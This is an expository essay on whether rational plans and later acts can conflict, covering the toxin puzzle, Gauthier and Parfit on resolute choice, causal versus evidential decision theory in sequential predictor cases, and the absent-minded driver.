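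At those rates the bank has no reason to break its promise, so its plan no longer conflicts with its preferences. But *Reputation and monetary policy* (Barro, 1986) notes that this works only if there is no final year. In a final year the bank would have no reputation left to protect and would deliver 4%. The public would expect 4% that year whatever happened, so the bank would have nothing to lose by breaking its promise the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

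### Judging ways of deliberating

One remedy is to bind the government, for example with a law against building on the flood plain. Gauthier and McClennen argue that a rational agent can often carry out such plans without being bound.

Gauthier bases his argument on the two farmers who harvest alone because the first would not return the second's help. To exclude concern for reputation, he supposes that the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. This farmer can't sincerely promise to return the help, so his life goes worse than it could have, even though he reasons correctly at every step.

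Gauthier is not satisfied by the reply that the farmer did as well as a rational person could. The farmer is able to help, as he might not be with a broken arm, and only thinks that he lacks a good enough reason. So Gauthier proposes to judge ways of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes if he uses them. This includes the effects of the acts they lead him to perform and of the acts they make possible, such as giving an assurance. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would be better for the agent at the time.

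By this standard, the agent should drink the toxin. An agent who deliberates only about what lies ahead gets 0, while one who treats her intention as settling whether to drink gets 99. Gauthier compares the intention with a physical device. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as proof of her intention, that she spent the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. It would be rational to put up with this for a million dollars. Gauthier thinks it must then be rational simply to make up her mind, which gets her the same money without the unpleasant night.

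The comparison shows that she has good reason to make up her mind if she can, but not that she has reason to drink. On the couch she has no choice in the morning, whereas an agent who has only made up her mind still has to choose to pick up the glass.

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing losses. Sophisticated agents who bind themselves lose freedom and flexibility, as well as whatever resources the binding device requires. In one of his examples, A can settle for an outcome worth 3 to each player, or trust B to cooperate. If B cooperates, A can either cooperate too, which gives each of them 4, or take advantage of B, which gives A 5 and B 1. B foresees that a sophisticated A would take the 5, so B would not cooperate. A sophisticated A therefore settles for 3, although a resolute A could get 4.

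McClennen points out that decision theorists object to naive choice because naive agents lose money. He thinks that if doing worse counts against being naive, it should also count against being sophisticated. He accepts that agents who doubt their own capacity for rational choice have a weaker case for being resolute.

Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* discusses an objection by the philosopher David Velleman to this use of success. An agent who picks a way of choosing because it will bring her success is already using a standard of rational choice to make that decision, which begs the question of what the correct standard is. Velleman concludes that finding the correct standard means discovering what is true, and that success is the wrong test. His objection is a problem for Gauthier and McClennen, and for anyone who rejects naive choice only because it leaves the agent worse off.

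### Better off than never having adopted the plan

In the 1980s Gauthier held that it was rational to carry out an intention if it had been rational to form it and nothing unforeseen had happened since. This committed him to saying that retaliation could be rational after deterrence had failed. By 1994 he had changed his mind. Someone who makes a threat believes that doing so will make her life go better, he argued, and when the threat fails, she learns that she was wrong. He added the condition that carrying out a plan must leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it.

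| Case | What brings the benefit | If the agent carries out the plan | If she had never adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | Her intention at midnight | 99 | 0 |
| Hitchhiker | The driver's expectation that she will pay | $999,000 | $0 |
| Zero inflation | The public's expectation of zero inflation | A loss of 0 | A loss of 8 |
| Failed threat over the lane | Her neighbour's fear of a ruined lane | 0 | 6 |

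So it is still rational to drink the toxin, pay the driver and keep inflation at zero, but not to ruin the lane. Since the farmer can foresee that ruining it would be irrational, she can't sincerely threaten to do it.

The condition also rules out some attractive assurances. Suppose that harvesting alone is worth 5 to a farmer, while exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth 0. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so he would like to promise to return her help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0, when he would have had 5 without making it. Gauthier's condition then releases him from the promise. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns the help and 0 if he doesn't, so relying on him is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. She can get 9 by refusing to help, so she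 refuses, and the farmer is left with 5.

Gauthier tries to recover some of these gains by assessing general policies instead of single commitments. Suppose a firm threatens to retaliate if competitors cut their prices, and always carries out the threat if they do. Nine of its threats work and bring it 10 each, and one fails and costs it 20 to carry out. Carrying out the failed threat leaves the firm worse off, but the policy as a whole has brought it 70, so on Gauthier's view the firm can rationally retaliate. The policy can't include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would require the agent to bring disaster on herself, because no earlier gains could make up for that.

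This is a sensible limit, but it weakens Gauthier's original argument. He rejected the usual way of deliberating because an agent could expect to do better with another. The unlucky farmer could also have expected to do better, with 6.4 rather than 5, by being someone who kept risky promises even when they turned out badly. Gauthier replies that a person who carries out an apocalyptic threat knows that she is acting against her own aim. He admits that no way of deliberating can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in time.

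The agent holding the glass of toxin knows that drinking it will make her life worse. Gauthier answers that her situation is exactly what she hoped for when she formed the intention, so she hasn't learned that forming it was a mistake. This explains why she shouldn't regret the intention, but it is less clear why it gives her a reason to drink.

### Parfit on rational irrationality

Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) imagines a robber who threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man has a drug that will make him temporarily insane. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him, and the robber will probably leave. Parfit thinks the man should take it, even though while drugged he will beat his children because he loves them and burn his manuscripts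 because he wants to preserve them.

Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts then do only harm. They still result from a state that is good for the man to be in, so they are rational on Gauthier's view. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

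This example may not count against Gauthier's 1994 essay, which is about ways of deliberating. The drugged man isn't weighing his options, whereas the agent with the toxin understands her situation and drinks because of a plan she had good reason to adopt. But Parfit's basic point doesn't depend on the drug. Someone can have good reason to become the kind of person who would do something without having any good reason to do it.

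Gauthier thinks it is a defect in the usual theory that rational agents who follow it can do worse than others. Parfit answers that, under the usual theory too, agents should acquire useful dispositions when they can. The two theories therefore differ only on whether the resulting acts are rational, not on what sort of person to become. The usefulness of believing Gauthier's theory also does not show that it is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, that belief would be useful but still false.

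Gauthier and Parfit also disagree about deterrence. Gauthier argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. David Lewis had thought that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but not to retaliate. Parfit defends Lewis by arguing that deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate. If deterrence succeeds, there is no retaliation, and if there is an attack, retaliating can't make deterrence succeed.

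Parfit thus gives up the claim that if it is rational to adopt a policy, it is rational to carry it out. This is awkward in the toxin case because the billionaire forbids hypnotists and similar devices, so an agent who agrees with Parfit has no permitted way to make herself drink. She thinks it would be rational to form the intention to drink, but she can't form it just by deciding. Someone who sincerely believes Gauthier's theory can decide to drink and collect the money, whether or not the theory is true.

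### Keeping a rule after its point has gone

In ethics, the mistake of following a rule when doing so no longer serves its purpose is often called "rule worship". Parfit makes this kind of objection to Gauthier with a story about two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and he can see that she has. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

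Gauthier's early view implied that she should refuse and die. His later condition avoids this if dying would leave her worse off than if she had never become a threat-ignorer. But if she would have died long ago without this disposition, it has been good for her on the whole, even if it kills her now, so the condition again supports refusing. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would soon lead to her freedom. It is hard to see why she should die for a disposition just because it once saved her life.

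The same objection applies to the toxin. She formed the intention in order to get the money, and by the afternoon the money is in the bank. If the billionaire were likely to make more offers and would check whether she had drunk, she would have a forward-looking reason to drink. But then she would probably prefer to drink, and there would be no conflict.

A defender of Gauthier can say that this reasoning considers only the afternoon. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that rational acts and rational ways of deliberating conflict because we judge them differently, and that the verdicts agree if we judge both the same way. If we judge both as wholes, the course of intending and drinking is worth 99, and the way of deliberating that makes it possible is also the best available. If we judge both moment by moment, it is best at midnight to be someone who would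 drink, and best by the afternoon to have stopped being that person. This makes Gauthier's position more coherent, but someone about to drink can still ask why she should judge the course as a whole when only the illness lies ahead.

Parfit considers a version of Gauthier's view on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is good for the agent at the time of acting. The islander can then rationally hand over the coconut. But the traveller no longer benefits from being trustworthy once she reaches the city, so it would be rational for her to keep the $1,000. The agent with the toxin could also rationally decline to drink it, and if she knew this at midnight, she would again be unable to form the intention to drink it.

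## Can causal decision theory carry out the plans it chooses?

In the toxin puzzle, the agent loses her reason to drink once the billionaire has paid her. Similarly, a causal decision theorist who plans to one-box loses her reason to do so once the predictor has made its prediction. But under CDT, plans and acts can conflict even when the predictor has finished before the agent's first choice and nothing relevant happens afterwards.

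The trouble is that an agent learns something by choosing. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses a case devised by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. It begins with a button. Pressing it pays $1 if a reliable predictor expected the agent not to press it, and costs her $1 if he expected her to press it. Leaving it alone pays nothing. If *p* is her probability that he expected her to press it, pressing is worth

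(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

Suppose she starts with *p* = 0.1. Pressing is worth $0.80, so she leans towards pressing. But if she is about to press, the predictor probably expected it. Once *p* rises to 0.9, pressing is worth −$0.80 and she would rather not press. If she decides against pressing, *p* falls and pressing looks good again.

An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility, by CDT's standards, on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Neither option is ratifiable in the case of the button. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because it yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the agent believes about the prediction. Other problems have several ratifiable options, also called equilibria, and causal decision theorists disagree about which of them the agent may choose. Permissive CDT allows any of them. Best-equilibrium CDT,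 which Schwarz prefers, allows only those with the highest expected utility when each is evaluated on the supposition that she chooses it.

### Newcomb Insurance With A Coin

Schwarz adapts another of Ahmed's cases to show that these theories can recommend a policy and then recommend different acts. The agent faces two boxes. The transparent one is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. She can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always predicts her choice correctly, but he can't foresee how a coin will land.

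Before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether he correctly predicted how many boxes she took. A bet that he was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total payoffs, averaged over the coin where she tosses it, are:

| Policy | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
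| Two boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet he was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet he was wrong | $125 | $25 |

Suppose she can choose a whole policy at once. If she settles on one box, she is sure he predicted one box, so taking two and betting that he was wrong would pay $175. If she settles on two boxes, she is sure he predicted two, so taking one and betting that he was wrong would pay $75. So no policy with a definite number of boxes is ratifiable. If she tosses the coin, the two predictions are equally likely, and betting that he was wrong is worth (125 + 25) / 2 = $75. No other policy is worth more at those probabilities, so the only choosable policy is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong.

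Now suppose she makes the choices one at a time. After taking a definite number of boxes, she will bet that the predictor was right, because she is sure he was. After a toss, she will bet that he was wrong. Looking ahead to these bets, she has three ratifiable options at the first choice:

| First choice | Her later bet | What she expects |
|---|---|---|
| One box | He was right | $125 |
| Two boxes | He was right | $25 |
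| Toss | He was wrong | $75 |

Under best-equilibrium CDT, the agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and collects $125. The only policy she could rationally have chosen as a whole starts with a toss, so she can't rationally carry it out.

The agent who chooses step by step also does better than she would as a planner who controlled both choices at once. Schwarz explains this by two opposing effects. For any given contents of the box, the planner does at least as well. If it holds $100, both expect $125. If it is empty, the planner expects $25, whereas the step-by-step agent's acts would lose $75. But the planner has only an even chance of finding $100 in the box, because she can rationally settle only on a toss. The step-by-step agent can settle on one box and be certain that the money is there. Unlike Ulysses, who gained by binding himself, she should not use any power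 she has to bind herself.

Ahmed thinks his original case, which has no coin, undermines the argument for two-boxing. That argument relies on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows some particular alternative would be better. He thinks whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of acts. Yet the agent who takes one box and bets that the predictor was right knows she could have had $175 by making both choices differently.

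Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that she can't bring about the $175 at either choice. If she changed only the number of boxes, she would still bet that he was right and would get $25. If she changed only the bet, she would get $75. When she picks her boxes, her later bet is no more under her control than another person's act. This explains why each of her acts is reasonable, but Schwarz admits that it seems strange for it to matter whether she makes the two choices together, since her aims and her beliefs about the world are the same at both.

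### What survives under each version

The coin case shows that implementability can fail under best-equilibrium CDT. It is not a counterexample to stable continuation, because an agent who had tossed the coin would still want to bet that the predictor was wrong. Schwarz uses a different case to show that stable continuation can fail too.

An agent chooses whether to press one button, then whether to press a second. A predictor she considers infallible has wired the buttons based on what he expected her to do.

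| What she does | He expected only the first press | He expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Presses both | $12 | $10 |
| Presses only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Presses only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Presses neither | $15 | $0 |

Pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable policy. If she plans to press only the first, for example, she is sure that pressing neither would pay $15 instead of $12. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer get the $15, and stopping there becomes ratifiable. Stopping is worth $12 if she supposes that she will stop, and pressing again is worth $10 if she supposes that she will press again. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore requires her to stop, although her policy was to press both, while permissive CDT allows either choice.

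| Notion of agreement | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Stable continuation | Holds | Can fail |
| Implementability | Holds if she knows what she would do later | Can fail |
| Act-by-act maximisation | Can fail | Can fail |
| No gain from one departure | Holds for choosable policies | Holds for choosable policies |

Act-by-act maximisation fails because a policy may have the highest expected utility only while the agent expects not to follow it. If she is sure that she will take one box, the best policy in the first table is to take two and bet that the predictor was wrong. Once she has taken two, she is sure that the predictor was right, so she expects to lose the bet. The test of one departure avoids this problem, because a choosable policy is at least as good as any other while she expects to follow it.

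Schwarz's proofs cover finite problems in which the agent's basic desires stay the same and she learns nothing relevant about the world between choices. The main idea behind stable continuation under permissive CDT is that when she carries out the first part of a policy, she learns only what she was already supposing when she evaluated it. So if the policy was best on the supposition that she follows it, the rest is still best. This also requires that supposing a different later act doesn't change her earlier acts.

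Implementability requires two further assumptions. The first is that the agent always knows what she would do later if she made a given choice now. The second is that, if she is certain she will do one thing now and another later, she is certain that the earlier act would lead to the later one. Schwarz calls the second assumption debatable. He thinks the first often holds, because an agent who knows she will be rational can usually work out what she would do. It fails only when two later acts would both be permissible and she doesn't know which she would pick.

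A case in Schwarz's later post *A plan you shouldn't follow* shows why the first assumption matters. An agent can go through a left-hand door to a box with $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever of those two boxes she thinks the agent would take. Suppose the agent expects to go left and has no idea which box she would take on the right. The policy of going right and taking the black box then has an expected value of $5, as does the policy of going right and taking the white box, so the best policy is to go left. But if the agent went right, she would probably find $10 in whichever box she then took. Going left is therefore the wrong act, even though it belongs to the best policy and she expects to follow that policy.

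Permissive CDT keeps more of the agreement between policies and acts, but it may also permit a sure loss. In Ahmed's case with the single button, the agent can afterwards bet that the predictor was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't. She trusts him, so she will take the bet. Pressing is now ratifiable, because if he expected her to press, she loses $1 on the button and wins $0.50 on the bet, a net loss of $0.50, whereas not pressing would lose her $1.50 on the bet. Pressing would also lose her $0.50 if he hadn't expected it, so the loss is certain. Not pressing is also ratifiable and earns $0.50, so best-equilibrium CDT requires it. Schwarz counts this in favour of the best-equilibrium version, but adds that permissive CDT might avoid the loss if an agent who unexpectedly refrained from pressing would also refuse the bet.

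### Gallow's three boxes

Dmitri Gallow, a causal decision theorist himself, has a case that is harder to avoid by choosing one version of CDT over another. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a cycle. A predictor put nothing in the box he expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Whichever box she ends up with, there is an 80% chance that he expected it and a 10% chance that he expected each of the others. She picks a box and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one. If she has picked A, her options are worth:

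| | Keep A | Pay $60 for B |
|---|---|---|
| If she is sure she will keep A | $0 | $10 |
| If she is sure she will exchange it | −$70 | −$60 |

Exchanging is better by $10 either way, and also if she is unsure what she will do. The same is true of the other boxes, so an agent who follows CDT pays for an exchange whichever box she picks first, and loses $60 on average. Whatever the predictor did, she would have been $60 better off picking B at the start and keeping it than picking A and paying for B. She can carry out only policies that include an exchange, and none of those policies is choosable.

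Keeping a particular box isn't a ratifiable policy either, since an agent who plans to keep A will think that B probably holds $100. Schwarz concludes in *More troublesome sequential choices* that an agent choosing a whole policy should be undecided between the three policies of keeping a box. Strictly speaking, there is then no choosable policy that she fails to carry out. But she might act on one of the three without having chosen it, and after picking the box she would no longer want to keep it.

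Whether she should pay to exchange her box depends on whether the predictor can foresee which box she takes when she has no reason to favour any. If he can't, the three predictions are equally likely, so she should keep her box and save the $60. If he can, Schwarz accepts that she should pay. Suppose he is always right. If he expected an exchange, her first box holds a bill for $100 and the next is empty. If he expected her to keep her box, it is empty and the next holds $100. Either way, she gains $100 by exchanging, minus the $60 fee. She can see this before she picks a box, so she already prefers an exchange before the second choice.

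Gallow compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually reasonable acts leave everyone worse off. The agent's earlier and later selves are like separate people who can't bind one another. Schwarz objects that such tragedies don't arise among people who all want the same thing, and both selves want the largest total payoff. He thinks the set-up favours agents who follow EDT, much as Newcomb's problem does. Agents who follow EDT keep their boxes, so the predictor leaves the first box empty for them but puts a bill in it for agents who follow CDT.

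That comparison is only partly convincing. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers face boxes with different contents. Here, an EDT agent who picks B and keeps it faces the same three boxes as a CDT agent who picks A and pays for B. They end up with the same box, but the CDT agent has spent $60 to get it.

### Paying to avoid an offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an agent who pays to protect herself from her own later choice. On Sunday, a seller predicts which of two boxes, if either, the agent will buy on Tuesday, and puts $3 in each box she predicts the agent won't buy. The prediction is right 75% of the time. On Tuesday, the agent may buy one box for $1 or buy neither.

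An observer would expect the agent to lose money by buying a box, since the box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, and 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. But on Tuesday she treats the contents as fixed. The seller left at most one box empty, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it.

On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The agent can predict that she will buy a box, though perhaps not which one. Like an observer, she expects that purchase to lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20 to avoid it. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

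In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed blames such losses on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering. While the agent is choosing, CDT ignores what her act would reveal about things the act can't affect, but it counts that evidence before and after the choice.

Schwarz answers that the agent shouldn't buy a box on Tuesday, because buying isn't ratifiable. If she settles on one box, the other looks better. Declining isn't ratifiable either, since both boxes would then probably be full. She should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee which box she ends up with, she makes money on average and so has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that declining may still be better than buying.

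Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that unpredictability is much of a defence, because the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance and people are often predictable even when it hurts them. They mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller could also leave both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to randomise.

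Under a resolute version of CDT, the agent would avoid the Monday payment because on Tuesday she would follow the policy she would have chosen on Monday. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that her choices would then depend on when she made her first decision. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have committed to on Thursday, she one-boxes. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would be on Saturday, and she would take both boxes. It is hard to see why an unrelated decision on Thursday should change what she does on Saturday.

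EDT isn't dynamically consistent either. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would commit to one-boxing before she looks, but would take both boxes once she sees what they hold. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this less serious because seeing the boxes gives her new information, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the change in what CDT recommends. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind these objections, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem.

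### Should present desires match expected future ones?

Frank Arntzenius proposed a principle that would count against EDT. It requires an agent to desire something now exactly as strongly as she expects, on average, to desire it later. Schwarz recounts the argument in *Desire Reflection*. Mary faces a small Newcomb problem in which a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected her to take only that box. According to EDT, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing $2.

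Later, when she has forgotten what she chose, she will see inside the opaque box. Whether it holds $10 or nothing, she will hope that she took both boxes, because that would be worth $1 more. She knows this before she chooses, yet she prefers one-boxing. An agent who follows CDT prefers two-boxing at both times.

Schwarz replied with an ordinary lottery. A ticket costs $1 and gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning through a clerical error. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth $0.10, so she should buy. Suppose she later forgets whether she bought a ticket and then learns whether she has won. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, since she would then have $1 more. Yet buying was clearly rational. Once she knows the result, the ticket's effect on her chance of winning no longer matters to her, and she cares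 only about its price.

The lottery refutes the principle if desire means how welcome a piece of news would be. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, defends a version about choiceworthiness. If an agent would consider one act more choiceworthy than another given each possible answer to some question, she should already consider it more choiceworthy. The lottery is not a counterexample to this version, because learning that she will win doesn't make it wise to skip buying the ticket that may cause the win. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever was in it, and Schwarz thinks the agent should do so without waiting for the advice.

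Ahmed rejects this version too. He imagines a soldier who can spend her money on armour or on drink before a battle. Armour would greatly improve her chances of survival, so she should buy it. But suppose a time traveller first tells her whether she will survive. Ahmed argues that if she is going to die, armour is a waste of money, and if she is going to live, she doesn't need it. Schwarz answers that a soldier who is told she will die, and decides against armour, should expect to die from a blow that armour might have stopped, so she can hardly be content with her decision. He suspects that people will divide over this case as they do over Newcomb's problem, so the example would not advance the argument.

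Even if Schwarz's version is correct, an agent whose preferences stay the same over time may still be unable to carry out her best policy. In the case with the coin, the agent knows from the start that she will take one box, and at both choices she prefers to bet that the predictor was right. The combination she would like most, at both choices, is taking two boxes and betting that he was wrong, but she can't control both parts of it at either choice.

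## What makes a policy compatible with the agent's reasoning when it cannot tell its choices apart?

An agent with a poor memory may face the same choice twice without knowing whether it has faced it before. Its policy must then prescribe the same thing both times, and whether the agent wants to follow the policy depends partly on whether it thinks this is the first time or the second.

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if he passes both exits, he can't turn back and must sleep at a motel.

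```
First exit
 |
 |-- turn off ------> disastrous area, 0
 |
 |-- drive on
      |
      Second exit
       |
       |-- turn off ------> home, 4
       |
       |-- drive on ------> motel, 1
```

The driver is absent-minded and knows it. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. No plan is certain to get him home, so he plans to drive on.

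Then he reaches an exit. Since he has been following his plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and driving on is worth only 1, so he wants to turn off. Yet his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar, and he always knew that he would reach an exit. His new conclusion isn't stable either. If he is a driver who turns off, he would have done so at the first exit, so this must be the first exit, and he should drive on.

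Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles here. One is that an agent needn't revise its plan unless its information or tastes change. The other is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff, given its beliefs.

### Leaving it to chance

The driver can do better by randomising at each exit. If he drives on with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His policy is worth

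4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3. Randomising helps because the driver would like to act differently at two exits that he can't tell apart. An agent who never faces two choices that he can't tell apart can always do as well without randomising.

Whether the driver still wants to follow this policy at an exit depends on where he thinks he is and on what he thinks departing from it would change. If he made the trip 300 times, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so 3/5 of his visits would be to the first exit. We can take 3/5 as his credence that he is at the first exit.

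A causal decision theorist treats what he does at the other exit as fixed. If he is at the first exit and drives on, he will follow his usual policy at the second, for an expected payoff of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

- Turning off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Driving on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his policy.

An evidential decision theorist expects to do the same at both exits. If he now adopts a new probability *q* of driving on, he will use it at the second exit too. With the same credence of 3/5, the new policy is worth

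3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*)

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original policy. So he switches to driving on with probability 1/3, a policy he would have valued at only 1 in the bar. One could object that his new choice is also evidence about what he did at any earlier exit, so his credence should change with *q*. He would then switch to about 0.53 instead, still abandoning the best policy.

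### Thirding and double halving

The credence of 3/5 follows from generalised thirding, a rule that makes the agent's credence in being at a particular point proportional to the number of times it expects to be there. Under generalised double halving, the agent instead keeps the probabilities it gave in advance to complete courses of events, ruling out only those in which it never faces the present choice. If it faces the choice several times in one course of events, it divides that course's probability equally among those times.

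The driver's trip ends in the disastrous area with probability 3/9, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9. Every trip reaches an exit, so being at an exit doesn't rule out any of them. The trips that end at home or the motel reach both exits, so he splits their probability equally between the two. His credence in being at the first exit is therefore 3/9 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

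The rules take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and after the first awakening they make her forget it. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. Halfers answer 1/2, because she already knew she would be woken, so she has learned nothing about the coin.

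The driver keeps to his best policy under two of the four combinations of belief and decision theory:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised thirding | Turning off and driving on are both worth 1.6, so he keeps to it. | He prefers a lower probability of driving on. |
| Generalised double halving | Turning off is worth 1.33 and driving on 1.67, so he prefers to drive on for certain. | The policy is worth 4/3, more than any other, so he keeps to it. |

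EDT fits double halving because the driver does the same calculation at an exit as he did in the bar, so he gets the same answer. When he considers a new policy, he works out how likely each trip would be if he followed it and averages the payoffs.

CDT fits thirding because thirding weights the gains and losses at the two exits in the same proportion as planning in advance does. Suppose that in the bar the driver considers slightly raising the probability of driving on in his best policy. At the first exit, which he is certain to reach, driving on is better than turning off by 2. At the second, which he reaches with probability 2/3, it is worse by 3. The overall effect is proportional to 1 × 2 − 2/3 × 3 = 0, as it must be if no small change can improve his policy. At an exit, CDT adds up the same gains and losses, and thirding weights them by 3/5 and 2/5, so they cancel again: 3/5 × 2 −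 2/5 × 3 = 0. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with beliefs weighted this way, CDT never favors deviating from a policy that is best in advance.

Beauty miscounts under the other two combinations. Suppose that each time she wakes, she is offered a bet in which she wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.45, because she loses twice after tails. A halfer who follows CDT counts only the present loss and accepts, since 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. Piccione and Rubinstein use such a bet to argue against the halfer's way of forming beliefs. But a halfer who follows EDT would refuse it, because she expects to make the same choice on both awakenings.

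A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Left pays 5 after heads, and Right pays 2 on each awakening after tails. In advance, always choosing Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. On waking, the thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 and Right at 2/3 × 4 ≈ 2.67, so she chooses Right. She counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence in tails and again in the payoff of 4, because she treats her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way on both awakenings.

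EDT also fits double halving only if Beauty's choice is no evidence about similar choices that she can distinguish from it. Suppose that after heads she wakes in a red or a blue room, chosen at random, and after tails she wakes once in each. Seeing a red room rules out heads with a blue room, so even a double halfer's credence in heads falls to 1/3. If she also takes her choice as evidence of what she does in the blue room, she again counts the second awakening twice and chooses Right. The condition is hard to accept here because the choices differ only in the colour of the walls.

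### Can the driver change his mind at only one exit?

Economists have disagreed about what the driver should take himself to control. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) discusses the replies to Piccione and Rubinstein's original article. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the driver can determine only what he does at his current exit, so only the test with CDT and thirding makes sense. On their view, the best policy passes that test and there is no paradox.

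Piccione and Rubinstein replied by asking why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no sign of what he will do in identical circumstances later. If he expects to use any new policy at later exits too, and his credence about which exit he is at fits his old policy, the only policy he will keep to is driving on with probability 4/9. Evaluated from the bar, that policy has an expected payoff of about 1.19. They found both assumptions plausible but neither universally valid.

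Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to reach an exit first. The best policy is then the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. But there is also an equilibrium in which one always turns off and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the driver can get from any policy. He can't carry it out because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

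Under thirding, the driver can also be content to follow the policy while disagreeing with his earlier self about what the trip is worth. In the bar, he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At an exit he expects 1.6 and would refuse that price, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. His valuation rises because thirding gives extra weight to trips that reach both exits, and those trips pay better on average.

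All of this assumes the driver can randomise, for example by tossing a coin. If he can't, a driver who follows CDT with thirding can't keep to either policy. If he plans to drive on, he prefers to turn off. If he plans to turn off, he concludes he must be at the first exit, where driving on once and then turning off would get him home. Under EDT with double halving, he is content to drive on, since turning off everywhere would leave him with 0. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version.

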